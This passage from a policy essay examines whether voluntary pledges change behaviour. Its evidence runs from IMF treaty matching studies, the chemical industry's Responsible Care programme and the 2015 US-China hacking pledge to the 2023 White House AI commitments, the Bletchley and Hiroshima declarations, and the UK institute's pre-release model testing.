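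The preferred analysis matched each country that signed with a nonsignatory that had the same recent history of restrictions, a similar economy, and similar signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. It found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

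That interval includes von Stein's 13 points, so the two sides disagree less about the numbers than about how to describe them. Matching also can't rule out unmeasured differences between countries that look alike in the data. The evidence favours some constraint in the first year or two, but much less than the raw 50-point gap suggests.

Simmons and Hopkins argued that treaties both screen (affect who joins) and constrain (affect what members do afterward) because ratifying one takes more political effort than announcing a policy. Most AI declarations are closer to announcements, so they should do less of both. A matching study isn't possible with only six or ten signatories, so anyone judging these declarations has to rely on dates, documents and what non-signatories did.

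### Responsible Care

The best evidence on promises made by companies comes from the American chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, who studied American trade associations' environmental codes, noted that such codes have emerged in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

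Every member of the association had to adopt six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results a company should achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time researchers first examined the results, the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

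In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of the firms were members of the programme in 1990. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and industry.

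Members started out dirtier than comparable firms. This is the reverse of the selection effect in the table above, and King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain from the programme's reputation. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. None of their tests showed members improving faster.

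The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% over the decade, which the association could have cited as a success. But improvement sped up after 1990 only among firms outside the Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critical attention to non-members. If so, it reduced pollution by companies that had made no pledge, while shielding its members from some criticism.

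Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought the earlier study had not dealt properly with selection. They also distrusted one of its measures of output, because a factory whose production had fallen by 20% might report the ratio of new to old output as 0.8, 8 or 80. They looked for factors that affect whether a company joins the programme but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on the chemical company Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey makes it cheaper for Dow to meet the programme's standards, so Dow is more likely to join, but it does not directly make Dow's plant in Louisiana cleaner. If the Louisiana plant performs differently once Dow belongs to the programme, the programme is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow learns a technique in New Jersey and uses it in Louisiana.

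An early version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no reduction in pollution relative to output. The version Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of the average decline. The change in results between versions makes the exact figure less reliable, but neither version shows an average benefit.

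In 2002 the industry answered its critics by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members had to have outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) used a difference-in-differences comparison of 1,136 facilities over the same period and also found no statistically significant effect on the likelihood and severity of accidents.

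These results should lower expectations of AI promises that rely on auditors, although certification could have had a small benefit that was lost in noisy data. The certifiers examined whether a company had a proper management system, and a company can have excellent procedures for handling emissions and still emit too much. Similarly, confirming that an AI developer has a testing team does not establish that its models are safe.

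King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, which another researcher judged highly successful. The institute's inspectors were backed by a federal regulator that could act on their findings. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

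In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to benefit its own companies. The promise had no legal force and did not cover ordinary espionage. The best-known evidence that China kept it, at least for a time, is a count by FireEye, an American computer security company. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a FireEye report, covered 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. FireEye had recorded about 60 network intrusions by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

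The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and in late August, weeks before Xi's state visit, newspapers reported that American officials were preparing to impose them on Chinese firms. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and bringing their scattered hacking units under tighter control. FireEye attributed the decline to a mixture of these reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

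The promise may still have mattered, because it gave Xi a way to avoid sanctions without admitting anything and gave American officials a standard to cite later. But the threat of sanctions probably caused most of the change in China's behavior, and China had already begun to carry out the decision it announced.

A security vendor can count only the intrusions it detects, so its figures would fall if hackers became stealthier, not only if they stopped. The promise also covered only commercial theft, and a vendor can't tell the purpose of an intrusion from the intrusion alone. FireEye's figures are somewhat more believable, though, because a company that sells protection from hackers gains little by announcing that there are fewer of them.

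Allegations that China had broken the agreement came almost at once. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, a rival vendor, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had begun trying to break into American technology and drug companies the day after the announcement, and that it had blocked the attempts. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said China was violating the agreement, and in December prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over a long campaign of commercial theft. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from American goodwill.

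### Five tests for promises about AI

These precedents suggest five questions to ask of any declaration on frontier AI.

1. **Is the promise specific and dated?** "We will give an external evaluator two weeks with every new model, starting in January" can fail. A promise of "ongoing reduction", like the one in the chemical codes, is almost impossible to break.
2. **Can outsiders check it?** King and Lenox could study a voluntary programme only because the law forced factories to report their emissions, and they warned that such research would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable register of which tests developers ran or what they found, so outsiders often depend on the developer's own account.
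3. **Did signing cost anything?** The cost might be money, a delayed product or a condition that companies had to meet before they could join. The Fund discouraged countries from accepting Article VIII until they were ready. The chemical association let in firms with poor records.
4. **Did signatories change more than non-signatories?** This is the calculation in the table. It becomes impossible if every frontier developer signs. A researcher can then compare conduct the declaration covers with conduct it leaves out, such as testing for biological risks against testing for fraud, although a company may simply move effort from one to the other.
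5. **Did the change follow the text, or some other cause?** A change that began before the declaration needs another explanation, unless companies were preparing to sign. One that began afterwards may still be due to a new law, an accident, a large customer's demands or a model with more dangerous abilities.

An observer can answer the first three questions on the day of signing, but the last two may take years. The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because a precise and verifiable promise may have no effect if the developer was already doing what it promised. A vague promise that nobody can check may still have changed something inside a company, though no outsider will be able to show it.

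The same questions help identify a declaration aimed mainly at voters or customers. Its duties will be too vague for any signatory to be caught breaking them. Leaders or chief executives will attend a prominent signing ceremony with cameras present, which may come soon after a scandal or shortly before a vote. Afterwards, no official will be in charge of the declaration, and there will be no deadline, published report or second meeting where signatories have to account for what they pledged at the first.

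Ceremony is the least reliable of these signs, because publicity also creates audience costs, and a government that seriously wanted to bind itself would want people watching. The absence of follow-up is more telling. A government that wants companies to change has a strong reason to check whether they did. If it wanted only the announcement, it has nothing to gain from checking, and the results could discredit the announcement.

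## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted the leaders of seven American companies at the White House and announced that they had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had done. The commitments have also outlasted the Biden administration, so they offer some evidence of what happens to a promise when the government that received it leaves office.

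### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to:

1. red-team their models before major public releases, which means having people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its flaws
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments, and set up or join a forum for doing so
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and dishonest insiders
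4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bug bounties (payments for finding flaws)
5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations of significant new models
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

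The red-teaming commitment is fairly specific about what testers should look for, including whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and whether it can copy itself. The last commitment includes little that an AI company wouldn't want to do anyway. None of the eight has a deadline, a minimum amount of testing or a result that a model must achieve.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed a larger gap. The companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or when a company should let anyone download a model's weights, as Meta had done with some of its most advanced models. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it and release the model without clearly breaking any of the eight commitments. This would be hard to reconcile with the preamble, which refers to a duty to make products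 safe before release, but the preamble doesn't define "safe".

A scope clause also limited the commitments that concern particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these commitments covered no released model on the day they were announced.

How many later models the commitments cover depends on the word "current". If it means July 2023, they cover most of the large models that followed. If it means the time of each new model's release, they cover only models more powerful than every rival, and a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to red-team its models under them.

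Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build a model stronger than GPT-4, so the July clause would have exempted most of their work. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which they signed, instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own previous best. This is stricter for a company behind the frontier, which must test each new best model even if a rival's is better.

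The September text is also less strict. Companies promise to red-team "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and to consider the listed dangers only where relevant to the model's capabilities and use. These qualifications are reasonable for a company that makes photo-editing software, but they make it harder to show that a company has broken a commitment, since it can argue that a danger it ignored was not relevant.

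Apple joined the commitments in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Elon Musk's xAI never publicly joined them, though it signed the 2026 accord. FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had asked xAI to join (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

### Promises ahead of an executive order

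Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the July text describes the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, expected to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), delivered at the announcement, Biden promised executive action in the coming weeks and said that new laws and oversight would be needed. By September the administration was preparing an executive order, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

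The officials who received the promises were also drafting AI rules, which gave the companies a reason to cooperate that had little to do with their customers. A company that looked responsible might hope for lighter rules. Ee and O'Brien thought it was unclear whether the commitments would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

The announcement was also aimed at voters. The Washington Times (2023) reported that day that the administration wanted to be seen acting on AI while Congress debated. Three days later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the government had not explained how it would hold the companies to account. According to Wang and colleagues, the government never created a way to monitor them.

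The lack of monitoring suggests that the announcement was much of the point. But Biden signed the executive order on AI that October, and the administration later said that the order built on the commitments. If the administration had cared only about the announcement, it would have had less reason to follow it with rules.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights, for example, are whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

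The researchers then looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so they judged each company only on what it had chosen to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship model.

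A company received 1 point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four researchers discussed the rest. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the initial agreement was decent, but many scores still depended on judgment. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

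A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied. OpenAI satisfied 25 and had the highest score, 83.3%. Apple satisfied four and came last with 13.3%.

| Signed | Companies and overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.4%, Adobe 36.7%, Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
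| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

The average for all sixteen companies was 53.3%. That figure and those in the table come from the results section of the paper in the proceedings of the 2025 AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) conference. Its abstract gives 54%, and the conference's web page gives 52%. A misprint in Adobe's score may explain part of the discrepancy. The listed scores average 52.5%, and the published averages are correct only if Adobe scored about 50% rather than 36.7%.

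The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 24 points higher on average than those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

Being a large developer of frontier models seems to have mattered more than signing early. Inflection signed on the same day as OpenAI but scored no higher than Palantir or Scale AI. The other six July signatories, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74.4%.

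The researchers also scored each commitment separately. The average score for securing model weights was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each satisfying two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats. The results section instead gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

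Companies scored an average of 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and eight scored zero. This is more surprising than the result for model weights, because a bug bounty works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every listed danger, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

### What the scores can bear

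The scores measure disclosure. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate evidence, but the company may still have done what it promised.

This matters most for model weights, because a company that explains its defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero develop few models of their own. Although the 17% average strongly suggests that outsiders couldn't tell how well companies were guarding their weights, it is only weak evidence that companies were guarding them badly.

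Some scores are probably too high. The average score for watermarking and related tools was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models often received the points automatically. Four indicators cover these tools, so the automatic points could add as much as 13 percentage points to a company's overall score. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when the company was doing something that undercut it. For example, Meta received a point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

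The overall score also depends on how many indicators each commitment happens to have. Public reporting has seven and model weight security has three, so a company gains more than twice as much from complete reporting as from complete security. Someone worried mainly about theft of model weights would rank the companies differently.

A more basic problem is that the study has no baseline. Nobody scored the companies in July 2023, so we don't know how much they changed after signing. OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google also had safety teams before they signed. If OpenAI would have scored a hypothetical 75% on the day of the announcement, it improved by only 8 points, and some of that improvement would probably have happened without the commitments.

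The study has no control group either, because all sixteen companies had signed the commitments. A researcher could score xAI on the same indicators, but a comparison with one company would prove little. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future commitments report what they did within six months, partly to clarify whether signing changed what they did.

All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since customers want to know what a product can do. Companies scored much lower on securing model weights and rewarding people who find flaws, where customers put less pressure on them. These scores are what one would expect if companies mostly did what already suited them, although secrecy about security could explain part of the pattern.

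Two changes followed the July announcement. Four of the signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum five days later, which matches the promise to set up or join a forum. But companies do not create an industry body in five days, so they must have planned it while negotiating the commitments or earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments. The government set up that institute only after the announcement, so the agreements were new conduct. But the institute's existence may explain them better than the promise to share information does, since fourteen other signatories had made the same promise and did not satisfy this indicator.

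An earlier review by MIT Technology Review reached a similar conclusion. In 2024, the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the magazine found that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but that it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

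### A yardstick for critics

Sixteen companies accepted nearly the same wording, which critics could then quote back to them. This is an argument for the commitments even if companies did not keep them voluntarily.

In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compared the companies' conduct with their commitments. He said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, although the commitment covers weaknesses in AI systems. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test specifically for this but did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Without the commitments, Meta could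 have ignored the question more easily.

The companies also reported on their own progress. Google published an update in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024, which FedScoop took as some evidence that the commitments had pushed companies to be more open. Anthropic published a page matching each of its voluntary commitments to the actions it had taken. Such reports are useful even when they overstate progress, because outsiders can dispute them. Meta, for example, claimed to have fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because the commitment requires more than public disclosure.

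But the commitments are vague, which limits what critics can prove. Stein-Perlman conceded that most companies were technically meeting most of them, and that even a bug bounty with large exclusions "arguably complies". OpenAI reportedly put GPT-4o through its internal safety testing in a single week, and one whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. This sounds reckless, but it is hard to say that OpenAI broke the red-teaming commitment, because it sets no minimum time for testing.

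Critics also used the commitments to argue for legislation. In Senate testimony, Harris (2024) called them positive steps but cited them as evidence that self-regulation was not enough. One of his arguments concerned competition. In 2018 Facebook reduced the number of viral videos people saw, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook and Instagram later brought such videos back to compete. An AI developer that tests for longer than its rivals could lose customers in the same way, and a standard for judging developers does not reduce that loss.

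The yardstick argument is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly companies explaining themselves. In its reply to Stein-Perlman, Meta told the public something about its testing but did not promise to add the missing test.

### After the change of president

Donald Trump won the November 2024 election after promising to repeal Biden's executive order. FedScoop then asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Only three clearly said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed.

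Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the Trump administration, as it had with Biden's. Amazon, IBM and Salesforce spoke in general terms about responsible AI, and IBM also opposed mandatory outside audits. FedScoop published no response from the other seven companies.

All three companies that reaffirmed their promises scored below the average in the study by Wang and colleagues, while two of the four highest scorers wouldn't comment. Repeating a promise to a reporter takes little effort, so these answers are weak evidence of how the companies behave. They are better evidence of how the companies wanted to appear to the incoming government. A company might have avoided the subject because it planned to drop its commitments, or because it saw no advantage in praising a policy associated with Biden.

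The experts FedScoop interviewed disagreed about what would follow. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected less federal pressure and less attention to safety. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. If he was right, the commitments were durable largely because the companies already wanted to do most of what they had promised.

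Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 but left the commitments alone. They had no legal force, so he had nothing to repeal, and any company could stop following them. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, and that separate promises about sexual images made with AI remained there. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark later said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

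The episode shows that an outside group was still checking after the government had lost interest, and that a public complaint could get a senior executive to repeat the promise. That is a small audience cost, though again the company responded only with words. The removal does not show that Anthropic changed how it tested or secured its models.

Scoring the companies again would be a better test. If pressure from the Biden administration had kept the companies to their commitments, their scores should have fallen after it left office. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence twenty days before Trump took office, so their scores can't show whether this happened, but those scores would make a good baseline for a second study.

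The commitments also have no clear end point. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the text does not say whether a state law would count, and nobody is responsible for deciding. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page now describes a framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside the company's own voluntary safety policy. A signatory could argue that such laws have replaced part of its 2023 commitments.

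## Declarations by governments alone: Bletchley, the Hiroshima code and the later summits

Companies made the White House commitments themselves, but governments have also told developers what to do in declarations that no developer signed. The first two appeared within days of each other in autumn 2023. One was a code of conduct from the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large, rich democracies. The other was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on 1 November at a summit that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted at Bletchley Park.

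### What the Bletchley Declaration asks of developers

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments say what they expect of developers in only two sentences. In the first, they "affirm" that companies building unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, through testing and "other appropriate measures". In the second, they "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The first sentence only states an opinion, and a company can ignore the second without breaking a promise.

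The governments reserved a stronger verb, "resolve", for their own actions. They resolved to cooperate on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research and keep talking. Even here they left themselves discretion, using the phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" five times.

The declaration does not name a company, set a deadline or say what a developer should do if a model fails a test. It does not mention protecting model weights, which the White House commitments had covered in July. It calls for more "public sector capability" but does not say that governments will test models before release.

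Critics noticed the lack of detail at once. Martha Bennett of the advisory firm Forrester told The Next Web (2023) that the declaration would have no real impact on how governments regulate AI, and that the countries would not have agreed to it if it had contained meaningful detail. Downs and colleagues similarly argue that governments choose agreements they can keep without changing much.

Two other critics objected instead to the declaration's subject. Lewis Liu, who ran a machine learning startup, thought large AI companies had shaped the agenda to dominate policymaking and shut out competitors, a worry that makes sense only if the declaration would have some effect. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, said that talk of losing control of AI distracted from discrimination, job losses and environmental damage.

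The summit was useful to Sunak at home. In his closing speech (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*), he spoke of "giving people the peace of mind that we will keep them safe", and GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* later described the summit as his "crowning moment". But Bennett also thought it was important for governments to show they were willing to cooperate, and China and the United States had both endorsed the text.

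### The institutions that followed

Defenders of Bletchley point to the institutions that came after it. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the summit series aimed to strengthen the science of frontier risk, give companies a venue to present and improve their safety frameworks, and build international cooperation.

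The scientific aim produced the clearest result, and governments did what they had resolved to do. Britain coordinated 30 countries on the first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of the evidence, and published it before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. The survey gives regulators and developers a common account of the risks, but developers can read it without changing what they do.

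Britain also used the summit to launch an AI Safety Institute to test models, but the work had begun earlier. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute was a permanent version of an existing body, the Frontier AI Taskforce. By the following May, the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes too, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Biden had signed his executive order on AI just before Bletchley, so the American institute may owe as much to that order as to the declaration.

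### The promise of testing before release

The promise that mattered most to developers came the next day in a second document, the chair's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten governments and the EU met ten companies and company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. China did not take part. According to the statement, the participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Under the statement, tests for serious dangers should take place before and after deployment.

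Sunak described the outcome more firmly. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, he said the leading developers had joined governments in committing to test new models for safety before release. But the chair's statement contains no commitment that any company will give the British institute a model. It also gives each government a role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies were American, so they could reasonably argue that their own government should do the testing.

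In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that London-based Google DeepMind had given the institute access to models before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without allowing time for British testing. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

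Politico relied on unnamed sources, and a company might have shared a model confidentially. But the results the institute published that May came from publicly available models, which is consistent with Politico's report. Six months after the summit, the testing promise had apparently changed little at the large American developers.

Access improved a lot over the next two years. The British institute reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to evaluate frontier models before deployment, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. OpenAI might have found some of these on its own, but this is still good evidence that an external evaluator changed a product, and much stronger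 evidence than a company's statement that it values testing.

### Why Britain got access

The declaration, the institute's own abilities and the developers' self-interest could each explain the improvement. Comparing Britain with Germany and the EU helps separate these explanations, because both also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the testing statement.

In April 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute had tested Anthropic's model Mythos. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI) said that talks with Anthropic had given the agency insight into how the model worked but no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic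 skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain, Germany and the EU had endorsed the same texts but got very different access, so the texts cannot explain the difference.

The institute's money and skill are a better explanation. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, credited early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. He is not neutral, but his account fits the timing, since access widened as the institute gained experience. By May 2024 it was opening an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. Britain also differs from Germany in other ways, such as having Google DeepMind in London, and one comparison can't rule these out as explanations.

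The declaration may still have helped indirectly. A prime minister who has publicly said his government will test AI models has a reason to fund the testing. If the summit brought the institute a larger budget or better recruits, it contributed to the GPT-5 fixes, but the size of that contribution is hard to judge because the institute grew out of an earlier taskforce.

Developers also had their own reasons to cooperate. An institute with specialists in biological weapons and hacking gives a company a second opinion that it might struggle to get elsewhere. If self-interest sustains the arrangement, a company can be expected to withdraw when testing becomes inconvenient, and this may have happened in September 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos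 5.1 before release. The decision reportedly caused concern inside the British government.

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports about Claude 3. The government's public response was mild. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Officials did not try to deter other developers from withholding models by criticising Anthropic. They may have judged that a public quarrel would put future access at risk, a common difficulty for an evaluator that depends on developers' permission.

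Anthropic's reasons are not known. One possible reason is an American executive order from June 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order envisages developers voluntarily letting the US government preview the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preview can last up to 30 days. But OpenAI is subject to the same order and gave Britain early access to Astra, so the order is at most part of the explanation.

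Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but declined to rule out a law on pre-deployment testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A developer that expects a law if it refuses has more reason to cooperate than the Bletchley texts alone provide.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out much more for developers to do than the Bletchley Declaration. But much of its list of eleven actions repeats the White House commitments, including those on outside testing, public reports on new models and the danger of models copying themselves. Inflection AI had signed those commitments, and its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* praised the new code for building on them. A company that had already made the commitments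 gave up little by supporting the code.

The text is also unclear about who is promising what. Most of the actions are ones that organisations "should" take or that governments "encourage". But in several places it uses the phrase "organizations commit", although governments wrote the code and companies were only free to endorse it.

The governments kept the one promise they made for themselves, which was to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would help keep organisations accountable. In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, to help create a monitoring mechanism. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it in February 2025, about fifteen months after the G7 published the code.

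### What the reports added

The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven areas, such as how an organisation identifies risks and who is responsible for incidents. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. Reporting is voluntary, but a company that takes part makes claims under its own name that others can dispute.

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, nine Japanese companies and a South Korean preparatory school. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not report. Participants must come from places that belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that adhere to the OECD's AI principles. This rule appears to exclude Chinese developers.

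Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed review of these reports in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They read the first 24, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and interviewed some of those involved. Most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would show whether the programmes worked. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do.

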